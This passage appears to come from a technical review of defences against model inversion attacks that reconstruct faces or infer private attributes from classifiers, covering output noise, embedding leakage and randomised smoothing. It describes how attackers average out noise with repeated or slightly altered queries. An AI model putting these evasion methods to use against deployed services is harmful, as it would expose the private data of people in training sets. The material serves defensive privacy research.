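2. Draw a class y at random, with probabilities given by softmax(f/T). Softmax turns the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and the temperature T controls how random the draw is.
3. Look up q, the average confidence vector for photographs of class y. The operator computes these averages in advance from photographs that were not used to train the model.
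4. Set a limit on the total change, equal to ε · H. Here ε is a setting chosen by the operator (not a privacy budget), and H is the entropy of f, which is high when the model is unsure.
5. Within that limit, find the vector v that is closest to q, and release it.

Closeness in the last step means a small value of Σ vᵢ log(vᵢ/qᵢ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q itself is within the limit, the service releases q. Otherwise the solution is

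vᵢ = min(max(fᵢ, a·qᵢ), b·qᵢ)

with a below 1 and b above 1. Scores far below the class average rise to a times that average, scores far above it fall to b times the average, and the rest stay as they are. To find a, the algorithm raises it gradually until the increases add up to half the permitted change, much as water fills the lowest parts of a basin first. It finds b in a similar way from the other end. The calculation is fast, adding between 2.5% and 7.4% to the computing time in the tests.

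The random draw and the limit both depend on the model's confidence. A door camera with 200 names might use T = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the settings Zhuang and colleagues used for one of their FaceScrub models. If the model gives Alice a score of 0.93 for a photograph and the rest is spread evenly over the other names, the draw picks her 98% of the time. Even when it picks someone else, the limit keeps her score above 0.77, so the label doesn't change. If she scores only 0.5 for a generated face, the draw picks her 42% of the time, and the limit is loose enough for another name to get the highest score.

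Unlike randomised response, SSD therefore concentrates its false labels on inputs the model classifies with low confidence. These often include the rough faces at the start of an attack, but seldom real photographs of employees.

The table shows the attack success rates and the classifier's accuracy, first without SSD and then with it. IR-152 and VGG-16 are two kinds of image classifier.

| Test | IR-152 on CelebA | IR-152 on FaceScrub | VGG-16 on FaceScrub |
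|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror (confidence vectors) | 18.0% → 3.2% | 55.2% → 32.2% | 29.0% → 16.4% |
| C2FMI (confidence vectors) | 5.8% → 1.2% | 19.6% → 1.6% | 12.8% → 3.2% |
| BREP-MI (hard labels) | 26.8% → 1.8% | 50.6% → 9.2% | 28.2% → 10.8% |
| LOKT (hard labels) | 50.2% → 1.2% | 90.2% → 15.8% | 75.8% → 24.0% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 92.1% → 87.1% | 98.2% → 97.0% | 91.8% → 89.3% |

SSD's advantage over training-time defences is clearest for hard-label attacks. On the IR-152 model trained on FaceScrub, LOKT succeeded between 61.8% and 91.6% of the time against MID, BiDO, negative label smoothing and transfer learning, all of which reduced accuracy more than SSD did. For attacks on confidence vectors, the results are mixed. Mirror's success rate was 32.2% against SSD, only slightly lower than its 34.4% against BiDO, and the difference could easily be due to chance with only 100 people attacked.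 MID did better than SSD against C2FMI, limiting its success rate to 0.2%.

These rates come from the usual kind of evaluator, and the attackers did not adapt their methods to SSD. SSD's success against hard-label attacks also depends on the random draw. Raising the temperature made the draw more random and weakened BREP-MI, but lowered the classifier's accuracy.

### Noise on features and embeddings

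Some systems release much more than a label or a list of scores. In a split network, a phone or camera runs the first few layers of the model and sends the result, called intermediate features, to a server that runs the rest. The photograph never leaves the device, but features from early layers keep much of its detail, so anyone who intercepts them can try to reconstruct it.

Adding noise to the features before sending them is an obvious defence. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier methods that add Gaussian noise, drop features at random or apply differential privacy. It reports that these methods typically reduce accuracy by about 10% and still do poorly against an attacker who trains a decoder, a network that turns features back into pictures. The attacker can train the decoder on noisy features so that it learns to remove the noise.

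Their own defence, SiftFunnel, trains the part of the model on the device to send less information. It raised the reconstruction error by about 30% compared with the best existing defence, with an average accuracy loss of 3%. But it requires retraining, which altering the output was meant to avoid.

An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an input so that other programs can work with it. Hospitals and laboratories may share embeddings of DNA instead of the sequences themselves, hoping to protect patients. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, tested whether this protection works for three DNA models. They averaged each model's output for a sequence into a single embedding, and trained a decoder on public human DNA to recover the sequence from it. They scored the recovered sequences from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect copy and random guesses score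 between 0.34 and 0.44.

| DNA model | Short sequence | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.98 (10 letters) | 0.68 |
| Evo 2 | 1.00 (15 letters) | 0.67 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 (10 letters) | 0.51 |

Kreuer and colleagues did not test noise as a defence, but one of their results suggests that adding enough would be hard. They tried to identify one person among 1,000 from reconstructed 25-letter stretches of DNA, taken from known places where people often differ. With Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer v2, 32 such places were enough to identify the right person 99% of the time. With DNABERT-2, 256 were enough, even though its reconstructions were poor. Weak evidence from many places can be combined, so noise that only makes each reconstruction worse may not prevent identification.

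The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists several ways to blur embeddings, including adding Gaussian or Laplace noise and rounding each number. All of them also remove detail that legitimate users may need. This is a particular problem for DNA, because the rare variants that identify a patient may also be the reason for studying that patient's genome.

### Repeated queries and slightly changed ones

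If a service draws fresh noise for every answer, an attacker can average it out by repeating the same query. Suppose the service adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to Alice's score. The attacker can't reliably tell 0.93 from 0.91 with one answer, but the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of 0.005, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Random labels are even easier to undo. If a camera with 200 names releases the true label only 60% of the time, the most common answer in ten tries is correct more than 99% of the time.

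Zhuang and colleagues describe how an attacker could do this to SSD. The attacker submits one picture many times and uses how often each output appears to estimate the probabilities of the random draw. Those probabilities depend on the original scores, so the attacker can work backwards. At T = 0.1, if Alice comes up three times as often as Bob, her original score is higher than his by 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11.

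A server could block identical queries, but Zhuang and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which they did not test. The server uses a hash function to compute a number from the picture, then seeds the random draw with that number. The same picture then always gets the same answer, and the server doesn't need to store past queries. Purifier similarly chooses which training records will have their labels swapped only once, before the service opens, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

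The attacker can get around fixed noise by changing the picture very slightly. Altering one pixel by the smallest possible step barely affects the model's scores, but an ordinary hash function gives an unrelated number, so the noise is new. Querying a hundred such variants is about as useful as getting a hundred answers to the same query, each with new noise. Purifier is designed to recognise altered copies of its swapped records, but Yang and colleagues report reliable detection on FaceScrub only for changes smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary digital photograph is about 0.004, roughly 40 million times larger. BREP-MI doesn't need to make these alterations, because each of its probes is already a different picture.

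Zhuang and colleagues suggest handling small changes with a locality-sensitive hash, which usually gives similar pictures the same number. But noise that two pictures share can cancel out when the attacker compares them. If the service adds 0.04 to both 0.93 and 0.91, the attacker sees 0.97 and 0.95, and the difference is still 0.02. SSD changes the scores in a more complicated way, so the noise would not cancel exactly. The attacker can also choose pictures just different enough to get different numbers from the hash, and average over those instead.

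## How does averaging over noisy copies of a query hide fine detail?

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the query instead of the answer. The service classifies many noisy copies of the submitted picture and releases only the most common label, which usually stays the same when the picture changes slightly. An attacker can collect many noisy answers and average the noise away, but with smoothing the service does the averaging itself.

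The method began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues introduced it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave a stronger guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). In January 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed reading that guarantee as a privacy guarantee, which they call Robust Privacy.

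### The procedure

When someone submits a photograph to a smoothed door camera, the service takes four steps:

1. Make N copies of the photograph.
2. Add a separate random number to every pixel value in every copy, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Run each copy through the original model, called the base classifier.
4. Count the labels and release the most common one.

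Suppose N is 100, and the base classifier labels 97 copies "Alice Moreau" and three "Bob", so the camera releases "Alice Moreau". If she turns her head slightly, her count may drop to 96, but the camera still releases the same label.

With ever more copies, the vote settles on a fixed answer:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Here f is the base classifier, x is the photograph, ε is the Gaussian noise and g is the ideal smoothed classifier. g is deterministic, and a vote among N noisy copies only approximates it.

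Cohen and colleagues let the service abstain when the leading label is not far enough ahead to rule out chance. Jin and colleagues kept this option when they measured how well the defence hides a person's age. In their tests with reconstructed faces, they had the service always return a label, because otherwise the attack might have failed only for lack of answers.

The base classifier also has to recognise noisy pictures. A classifier trained only on clean photographs may do badly on them, so Cohen and colleagues added noise of the same scale to the training images.

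### The certified radius

The guarantee is a distance R around the photograph, called the certified radius. The ideal smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture closer to the photograph than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

In this formula:

- σ is the noise scale;
- pA is a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the leading label;
- pB is an upper bound on the probability that it gives a noisy copy any one of the other labels;
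- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326.

With σ = 0.05, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.025 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 0.116.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and moving the photograph moves the cloud. Suppose that 99% of the cloud has Alice's label. Nothing else is known about the base classifier, so the proof has to allow for the arrangement in which moving the cloud loses her label fastest. Cohen and colleagues showed that this is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. After a move of length r, Alice's share of the cloud is then

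Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

Her share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.05, to 63% at 0.1 and to 50% at 0.116, where the majority is about to change. No other boundary makes her share fall faster. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because some base classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer just outside R.

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. If values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 could mean changing one value from 0 to 1, or changing 1,000 values by about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A radius of 0.116 is very small by this measure. Kahla and colleagues ran their inversion tests on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, which have 12,288 values in colour. Changing every value by one step moves such a picture by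 0.43, nearly four times the radius.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.05, the distance between a typical noisy copy of such a picture and the original is about 5.5, or 48 times the radius.

### How the number of copies limits the radius

The service can't observe pA directly and has to estimate it from the vote. Even if all N copies have the same label, the true probability could be somewhat below 100%. A probability of p produces N identical labels with probability p^N. At a permitted failure rate of α, the service can rule out only those values of p for which p^N is less than α. The lower bound is therefore α^(1/N), and with pB set to 1 − pA, the largest possible radius is

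R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

The table shows this ceiling for σ = 0.05 and α = 0.01.

| Copies (N), all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.1% | 0.017 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 99.54% | 0.130 |
| 5,000 | 99.91% | 0.156 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.196 |

Certifying the radius of 0.116 from the earlier example would take at least 459 copies, all with the same label. Disagreement among the copies lowers the radius further. If the model labels 95 of 100 copies as Alice, the lower bound on pA is about 87.4% and the radius is 0.057. If it labels fewer than 63 as Alice, the lower bound is at most one half, and the service cannot certify any radius.

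Cohen and colleagues certify a radius in two stages. They use a small batch of copies to choose the leading label, then a separate, larger batch to estimate its probability, so a lucky first batch can't inflate the estimate. The failure rate α is the chance of reporting a radius within which the ideal classifier's label changes. They used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds for one large photograph. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

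The noise scale sets how wide a neighbourhood the operator aims to certify, and using more copies lets the service certify more of it. Each extra copy requires another run of the model for every query.

### From robustness to privacy

If every picture within distance R of the input gets the same label, someone who sees only the label can't tell which of them the camera received. Jin and colleagues base their definition on this. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the model gives x and every input within distance R of it the same answer. The probability comes from the noise used to certify the radius. In their January version, they defined the property as exact invariance, without α, and added the failure rate when the radius came from smoothing.

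The revised version expresses the guarantee as a game:

1. The attacker knows two inputs, x and x′, that are at most R apart.
2. A fair coin decides which of them goes to the model.
3. The attacker sees the released label and guesses which input it was.

Without the label, the attacker would be right half the time. The theorem is that the label can raise this by at most α/2.

The proof has two cases. With probability at least 1 − α the certificate is valid, so both inputs produce the same label and the guess is still right only half the time. In the remaining cases, the attacker might always be right. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

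(1 − α) · ½ + α = ½ + α/2

At α = 0.01, this is 50.5%.

If two records differ only in a hidden attribute such as age, the distance between them is the difference in age, in whatever units the model uses. Every age within R of the true value produces the same answer, so the compatible interval is at least 2R long, again with probability at least 1 − α. If a developer rescales age so that one unit is 16 years, a radius of 0.3 guarantees an interval of 9.6 years, or less if part of it falls outside the range of possible ages.

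The attacker doesn't know where this interval is centred. The ages that fit the answer may also cover a much longer range, because the certificate gives only a minimum length.

### A certificate does not show that smoothing helped

One limit of the definition is that an ordinary classifier already satisfies it, because any input that isn't on a decision boundary has some neighbourhood in which the label stays the same. Jin and colleagues point out that other verification methods, such as CROWN, could also supply the radius. But those methods only measure the neighbourhood, so the service would release the same labels as before and an attacker would learn just as much.

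The attribute measure in the January version had a related problem. It took every attribute value that fits the observed answer, then added all values within the certified radius of each one. But if the model gives the same answer throughout that radius, the added values were already in the set. The set can grow only if smoothing moves the boundary.

Averaging doesn't always hide fine detail. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, because a flat boundary divides the noise symmetrically. If a model calls everyone above a certain weighted total of age, blood pressure and medications "high risk", the smoothed model gives the same answers. It has a valid certificate, but the attacker's interval is no wider than before.

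Smoothing can even narrow the interval. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved that a bounded region of inputs with the same label shrinks under enough noise and eventually disappears. Suppose a model labels only people between 30 and 40 "eligible", and the noise has a standard deviation of 7 years. At 35, 52% of the noisy copies fall within the range, so the label stays "eligible", but at 32 most copies fall outside it. The smoothed model gives the label only between about 32.6 and 37.4, so anyone who sees it can place the person's age within 4.8 years instead of 10. The certificate at 35 is still correct, but it guarantees the label over an interval of only about 0.9 years. If the noise rises to 8 years, nobody gets the label.

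The other label's region grows by the same amount, so smoothing protects some people better and others worse. Classes that occupy small, compact regions lose the most. In tests by Mohapatra and colleagues on small photographs in ten classes, raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 cut the accuracy for cats from 67% to 22%, even though the base classifiers had been trained on noisy images.

### The boundary is still there

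Jin and colleagues describe the certified neighbourhood as a flat plateau, with the boundary pushed away from the queried point. But the smoothed classifier still has a boundary between any two inputs that it labels differently. An attacker who varies only age can find where the released label changes by repeatedly halving the age range. Smoothing may move that point, as in the example above, but it doesn't stop the search from finding it.

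An input close to a boundary gets a small radius or none, because its noisy copies split almost evenly between two labels. The theorem therefore gives the least protection where small changes matter most. Abstaining doesn't fully solve this, since a refusal suggests the input is near a boundary. Publishing the radius with each answer would reveal even more, because it indicates how strongly the noisy copies agreed.

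The theorem applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a real service releases the result of a vote over a finite number of noisy copies, N. Suppose Alice's true share of the vote is 99% at one photograph, which gives the ideal classifier a radius of 0.116. At a second picture 0.11 away, within that radius, her share could be as low as 55%. A service that uses 100 copies and always returns a label would then call the second picture "Alice" only about four times in five. A single answer would let an attacker tell the two pictures apart nearly 60% of the time, well above the 50.5% in the theorem.

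Cohen and colleagues noted that an attacker could exploit this weakness by choosing a picture just inside the radius to make the service abstain. They suggested certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading label stays ahead by a fixed margin. Using more copies also helps, because the vote is then uncertain only very close to the edge.

### No bound on what an attacker learns about training data

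In a reconstruction attack such as BREP-MI, the label-only method of Kahla and colleagues, the attacker chooses the query. Robust Privacy hides which of several nearby faces the attacker submitted, but the attacker already knows that. The attacker wants to learn what Alice looks like, and that information comes from her photographs in the training set.

The theorem limits how much one model's label changes between nearby pictures, but not how much its labels depend on the training data. Suppose a company trains two door cameras, one with Alice's photographs and one without, and both smooth their answers. Both cameras can have large certified radii for every picture an attacker submits and still give different labels to every picture of Alice. The attacker could then easily tell which camera was trained on her photographs.

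Lecuyer and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2018. Their defence protected the pixels of a submitted picture, but they stated that their training method "does not ensure DP [differential privacy] of training data".

The case for using smoothing against reconstruction therefore depends on a separate argument. BREP-MI gets its direction from the probes that the model no longer labels as the target. Jin and colleagues argue that if all the probes fall on a plateau, the model gives them the same label and the attacker has no direction to follow.

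That is true of probes within the certified radius, but BREP-MI's probes are probably much further apart. With 100 copies and σ = 0.05, the radius can't exceed 0.085. Brightening every value of a 64-by-64 colour picture by 0.05 moves it by 5.5, about 65 times that radius. BREP-MI's probes are steps in the generator's latent space, which can change a whole face, and under the theorem such different pictures can have different labels.

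An attacker can also keep searching on a plateau. In BREP-MI, the attacker takes it as progress when every probe keeps the target's label, and enlarges the sphere until the probes reach a boundary.

Smoothing might even make it easier for them to estimate which direction leads deeper into Alice's region from there. For deep models, Kahla and colleagues' limit on the error of their estimate grows with the model's nonlinearity. Smoothing could help because it restricts how sharply the vote can change. If p is a label's share of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(p) can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance, a result Cohen and colleagues cite from later work.

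Other effects could work against the attacker. Generated faces may lose Alice's label under noise more readily than her real photographs do, which would make a starting face harder to find. Her region may shrink, or its centre may move to faces that look less like her. The vote may also be inconsistent near the boundary, which would make some probes unreliable. The attack became less successful in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, so smoothing evidently interferes with it. But this result covers one attack, and the certificate doesn't establish which of these effects is responsible.

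### How the guarantee differs from differential privacy

Randomised smoothing came out of differential privacy, so their guarantees are easy to confuse. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as a database and each pixel as a record. They added enough noise to limit how much a small change to the pixels could affect the probabilities of the model's outputs. They then averaged the model's scores over many noisy runs and used the limit to prove that such a change would not alter the top label.

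The differential privacy (DP) guarantee covers a single noisy run. Lecuyer and colleagues wrote that the averaged result "does not satisfy DP" and was not meant to, since they needed it only for robustness.

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) made the connection exact by deriving Cohen and colleagues' radius from a newer form of differential privacy. This form uses the ratio r/σ to measure how easily an attacker can tell apart two pictures at distance r, with a lower ratio meaning better privacy. If the attacker may learn anything computed from k noisy copies, the ratio grows to √k · r/σ, because averaging the copies divides the noise by √k.

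Suppose two pictures are 0.01 apart and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.05. An attacker who sees one noisy copy, or any answer computed from it, can identify the original picture correctly at most 54% of the time. With 100 copies, the limit rises to 84%.

For most pairs of pictures, but not all, a majority vote reveals much less than the copies themselves. If the two pictures lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each 0.005 from it, a vote among 100 copies lets the attacker guess which picture was queried about 79% of the time. The success rate approaches 100% as the number of copies grows. Adding copies therefore weakens differential privacy for the query but increases the radius that Robust Privacy can certify. These results are compatible because only differential privacy has to cover pairs on opposite sides of a boundary.

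The table compares Robust Privacy with differential privacy for the query and with differentially private training, such as DP-SGD.

| | Robust Privacy | Differential privacy for the query | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Which of several nearby inputs produced an answer | Which of two neighbouring inputs produced an answer | Whether one record was in the training data |
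| Where the noise goes | Into copies of each query | Into each query or answer | Into the gradients during training |
| What it covers | Only inputs with a certificate, each out to its own radius | Every pair of neighbouring inputs | Every pair of datasets that differ in one record |
| Effect of more answers | None if the ideal classifier receives the same query again | The privacy loss adds up | None, because the noise is already in the weights |

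Robust Privacy does have an advantage when several models answer questions about the same person. One model's answer might narrow the person's age to between 36 and 60, and another's to between 20 and 41. Together they narrow it to between 36 and 41. But each certified interval is centred on the true age, so every age in the shortest one remains compatible with all the answers. The failure rates add up, so two certificates at α = 0.01 both hold with a probability of at least 98%.

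Jin and colleagues regard Robust Privacy and differentially private training as complementary. A company could use DP-SGD to limit what its model retains about each training photograph, then smooth the model's answers to protect the people in front of the camera. They leave open how to combine the two guarantees meaningfully.

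## How much attack success does the noise remove, and how much accuracy does it cost?

A certificate doesn't estimate how much harder smoothing makes an attack, so researchers have to measure this by running the attack. When Jin and colleagues did this for reconstructed faces, moderate noise cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 21%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%. Smoothing did much less to hide a person's age. Both results depend heavily on how the team measured accuracy and which attack they chose.

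### The face experiment

The target model, FaceNet64, recognises 1,000 people from the CelebA collection. Jin and colleagues attacked 100 of them with the label-only attack BREP-MI and used a separate FaceNet classifier to judge the results. They kept the attack's recommended settings, which Kahla and colleagues had tuned by hand on undefended models.

The undefended success rate of 73% is close to the rates found in other tests of the same attack on the same kind of model. Kahla and colleagues measured between 75.67% and 76.33% in three runs with different random starting points, and Nguyen and colleagues measured 73.93%. The smoothing results, however, come only from Jin's team.

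The team added noise only at query time and did not retrain the model. They tried ten noise scales, with standard deviations from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.10, and either 10 or 100 noisy copies of each picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and σ = 0.10 is about 25. The service always returned the label with the most votes.

For comparison, they also tested DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, and randomised response, which replaces some labels with random ones. The smoothing rows in the table are for 100 copies.

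| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 44% | 100% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 21% | 98.4% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 17% | 95.0% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 8% | 81.6% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.10 | 4% | 59.4% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 44% | 97.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 17% | 61.7% |
| Randomised response, 95% true labels | 71% | 95.4% |

With smoothing, low noise provides most of the protection and causes little of the accuracy loss. Going from no noise to σ = 0.05 lowers attack success by 52 points and accuracy by 1.6 points. Doubling the noise to 0.10 lowers attack success by another 17 points and accuracy by another 39.

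This is probably because the attack and the accuracy test use different kinds of picture. A clear photograph keeps its label under light noise because the model still assigns most of its noisy copies to the same person. BREP-MI learns only from probes that the model no longer labels as the target, so it depends on faces near the decision boundary, where light noise is more likely to change the label. Under heavier noise, the model starts to mislabel clear photographs too.

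The loss of accuracy can't explain the whole fall in attack success. At σ = 0.10 the model recognised 59.4% of the photographs. If attack success had fallen only in proportion to accuracy, it would have been about 43%, but it was 4%.

With 100 targets, the drop from 73% to 44% is well outside the margin of error. The difference between 21% at σ = 0.05 and 17% at σ = 0.06 is within it, so we can't tell from the table which of those two settings protects better.

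### Why DP-SGD and randomised response did worse

DP-SGD changes how a model is trained, so Jin and colleagues had to train a new FaceNet64 for each noise level. They clipped each photograph's gradient to a length of 10 and used noise multipliers between 0.01 and 0.05, which add very little noise. The resulting privacy budget, ε, ranged from 3.25 million at the highest multiplier to 115 million at the lowest, far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The two DP-SGD rows therefore show only how clipping and slight noise affect the attack.

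The team acknowledge this but argue that a meaningful privacy budget would have ruined the model's accuracy, a common problem with private training of neural networks. They think the gap between DP-SGD and smoothing is structural, because DP-SGD limits what a model retains about each training photograph, but BREP-MI gets its direction from how the model's answers change between queries, so a privately trained model can still have an informative boundary.

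That argument is reasonable, but the experiment only weakly supports the further claim that the gap is "not a tuning artifact". The team varied only the noise multiplier. They kept the batch size at 64 and the training at 50 epochs (passes through the data), although both affect how well DP-SGD works. They also had to replace the batch normalisation layers with another type, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each photograph. They report no results for a model with the new layers but no noise. Some of the fall from 73% to 44%, and some of the lost accuracy, may therefore come from the new layers and the choice of training settings.

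With randomised response, accuracy falls in step with the share of true labels, so releasing 95% true labels gives about 95% accuracy. This barely reduces the attack's success, because the false labels cancel out on average. They do slow the attack down. BREP-MI needs 32 target labels in a row to enlarge its sphere, and the chance that 32 answers are all true is only about 19%. But the attack can make up to 1,000 attempts at each radius, so that chance is high enough.

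With 100 targets, the success rate of 71% is also indistinguishable from 73%. In an earlier version of the paper, randomised response with 96% true labels gave 77%, which is higher than with no defence.

Randomised response would need far more false labels to stop BREP-MI at its published settings. With 77% true labels, the chance of 32 true labels in a row is about 1 in 4,300, so the attack would often use up its 1,000 attempts. But nearly a quarter of ordinary users would get the wrong name. Smoothing avoids this trade-off for clear photographs because the vote turns many unreliable labels into one fairly stable answer.

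The comparison leaves out Stealthy Shield Defense, which also stopped most BREP-MI attacks on a CelebA model. The two experiments used different models and accuracy tests, so their figures can't show which defence is better.

### Accuracy on the clearest photographs

The accuracy column is probably too favourable to smoothing. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 photographs, one for each person the model can recognise. According to the January version of their paper, they chose the photograph of each person that received FaceNet64's highest confidence score for that person.

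This choice largely explains the undefended accuracy of 100%. *Trap-MID* (2024), which presents a trapdoor defence, reports an accuracy of 88.50% on ordinary test photographs for an undefended model with the architecture behind FaceNet64.

Noise would probably reduce accuracy more on ordinary photographs too. If the model recognises a picture with 99% confidence, that confidence can fall a good deal before another name overtakes the right one, but at 40% a much smaller drop could change the answer. The result at σ = 0.03 shows that light noise doesn't affect the clearest photograph of each person, but it might well affect recognition of an employee who looks away from the door camera in poor light.

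The selection may also have favoured smoothing over DP-SGD. The smoothed service runs the original FaceNet64 on noisy copies. If that model was used to choose the photographs, they were the best possible ones for it, but not necessarily for the separately trained DP-SGD models. The paper doesn't specify whether the photographs came from the training set. If some did, the original model would have had a further advantage, because models are usually most confident about pictures they were trained on. DP-SGD is designed to reduce that effect.

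Training FaceNet64 on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did with their classifiers, would probably make it more accurate at σ = 0.08 or 0.10. The effect on the attack is hard to predict, because a model that recognises noisy faces better may also give the attacker better labels.

### Why did the attack fail?

Jin and colleagues attribute the fall in attack success to the plateau around each query, which gives the attacker no direction to follow. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation and with others.

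One possibility is that the attack never started for some targets, because BREP-MI can't begin without a generated face that the model labels as the target. *Trap-MID* reports this happening with a different kind of defence. The attack needed 553 iterations to find its starting faces on an undefended model, but on the defended model it hadn't found them all after 820,000, and its success rate was 0%.

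Smoothing could have a similar effect. At σ = 0.10 the model misnamed four in ten of the clearest real photographs, and it would probably misname a larger share of generated faces. The team do not report how many of the 100 targets had a starting face at each noise scale. That count matters because an attacker without a starting face can generate more faces or train the generator on more varied photographs, while one who has a starting face but no direction in which to move it needs a different search method.

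The certified radius is a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds. The team reported no certificates for the face experiment, but the formula for the largest possible radius still applies. At the 1% failure rate the team used elsewhere, ten copies at σ = 0.10 allow a certified radius of at most 0.033, and the attack succeeded 6% of the time. With 100 copies at σ = 0.03, the maximum radius is larger, at 0.051, yet the attack succeeded 44% of the time.

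This doesn't rule out the plateau explanation, since ten copies are too few to certify a large radius even where the ideal smoothed classifier gives the same label over a wide area. But an operator who takes a larger certified radius to mean better protection against face reconstruction could easily choose the wrong setting.

Errors by the evaluator could also distort these results. On an undefended CelebA model, Gemini accepted nearly as many of BREP-MI's reconstructions as the usual evaluator did, so the 73% baseline is probably not far off. The defended results are less certain, because smoothing makes a classifier more robust to small changes in its input. Smith and colleagues concluded from tests of adversarially trained models that a standard evaluator may badly underrate reconstructions from robust models. Smoothing at query time differs from adversarial training, so the same bias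 may not occur. A second evaluator, or a few people looking at the reconstructions, could check whether it does.

Nguyen and colleagues' label-only attack, LOKT, is stronger than BREP-MI. In their tests on an undefended FaceNet64 trained on CelebA, it succeeded 93.93% of the time, 20 points more than BREP-MI. Neither team tested LOKT against smoothing.

### Hiding a person's age

In the second experiment, Jin and colleagues repeated the search for a high-risk person's age, this time with smoothing on the insurance model. They varied σ from 0.1 to 1.0 and used 1,000 or 5,000 noisy copies of each record. These noise scales cannot be compared with those in the face experiment, because the inputs are medical values, not pixels.

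| Noise scale | Copies | Median compatible interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.50 years | 100% |
| σ = 0.6 | 5,000 | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| σ = 1.0 | 1,000 | 28.37 years | 81.95% |
| σ = 1.0 | 5,000 | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

The trade-off is much worse than for faces. With 5,000 copies, noise at σ = 0.6 lengthens the median interval by 4.2 years and lowers accuracy by 7.1 points. Raising σ to 1.0 adds another 2.2 years and lowers accuracy by a further 8.7 points. At the strongest setting, the service fails to give the right answer for about one person in six, and an attacker can still place a typical high-risk patient within a range of 30 years, compared with 23.5 without noise.

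At σ = 0.1 the median interval doesn't grow, even though the service can certify a radius of about 4 years. The certificate correctly guarantees that ages across a range of about 8 years would produce the same answer. But the attacker's median interval was already 23.5 years without the defence, so the guarantee describes uncertainty that existed before the service added noise.

Even heavy noise has a modest effect. The published radii imply that at σ = 1.0 the noise on a person's age has a standard deviation of about 16 years, yet the median interval grows by only 6.5 years. The likely reason is that smoothing doesn't move a flat boundary, and this model may weigh age against the other inputs in a roughly linear way, which would make its boundary nearly flat.

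The January version of the paper tested a different secret, a patient's body mass index (BMI), with a model that recommended insulin above a BMI of 33.4. The team trained this model to rely mainly on BMI, which makes the leak easier to see. Without smoothing, the recommendation revealed that the patient's BMI was above the threshold. With smoothing, the model also recommended insulin for some patients below the threshold, by up to 0.4 points at σ = 1 and up to 1.0 at σ = 3.

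| Noise scale | Correct answers | Refusals | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 96.36% | 3.64% | 0.56 |
| σ = 2 | 92.76% | 7.23% | 0.63 |
| σ = 3 | 89.04% | 10.96% | 0.65 |

In each row, the correct answers and refusals add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Nearly all of the lost accuracy therefore came from refusals, when the vote was too close to certify, rather than from wrong recommendations. For a medical service, refusing is much safer than recommending wrongly. But nearly all the refusals affect patients near the threshold, whose doctors may most want a recommendation.

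Tripling the noise raised the average radius by only 16%. More noise allows a larger radius, but it also brings more of the copies close to an even split, which reduces the radius.

### Do more copies improve both privacy and accuracy?

Jin and colleagues claim that taking more noisy copies improves both accuracy and protection, which is surprising because privacy defences usually lose accuracy to gain protection.

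The first is the certified radius in the age experiment. At σ = 0.1 it rose from 4.15 years with 1,000 copies to 4.97 with 5,000, a gain of 19.8%. Over the same range, the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify rises by 19.6% for any model, so the gain almost certainly comes from a tighter estimate. The ideal smoothed classifier was the same in both cases, and an attacker trying to infer someone's age would have noticed no difference. The median compatible interval at this noise scale did not grow.

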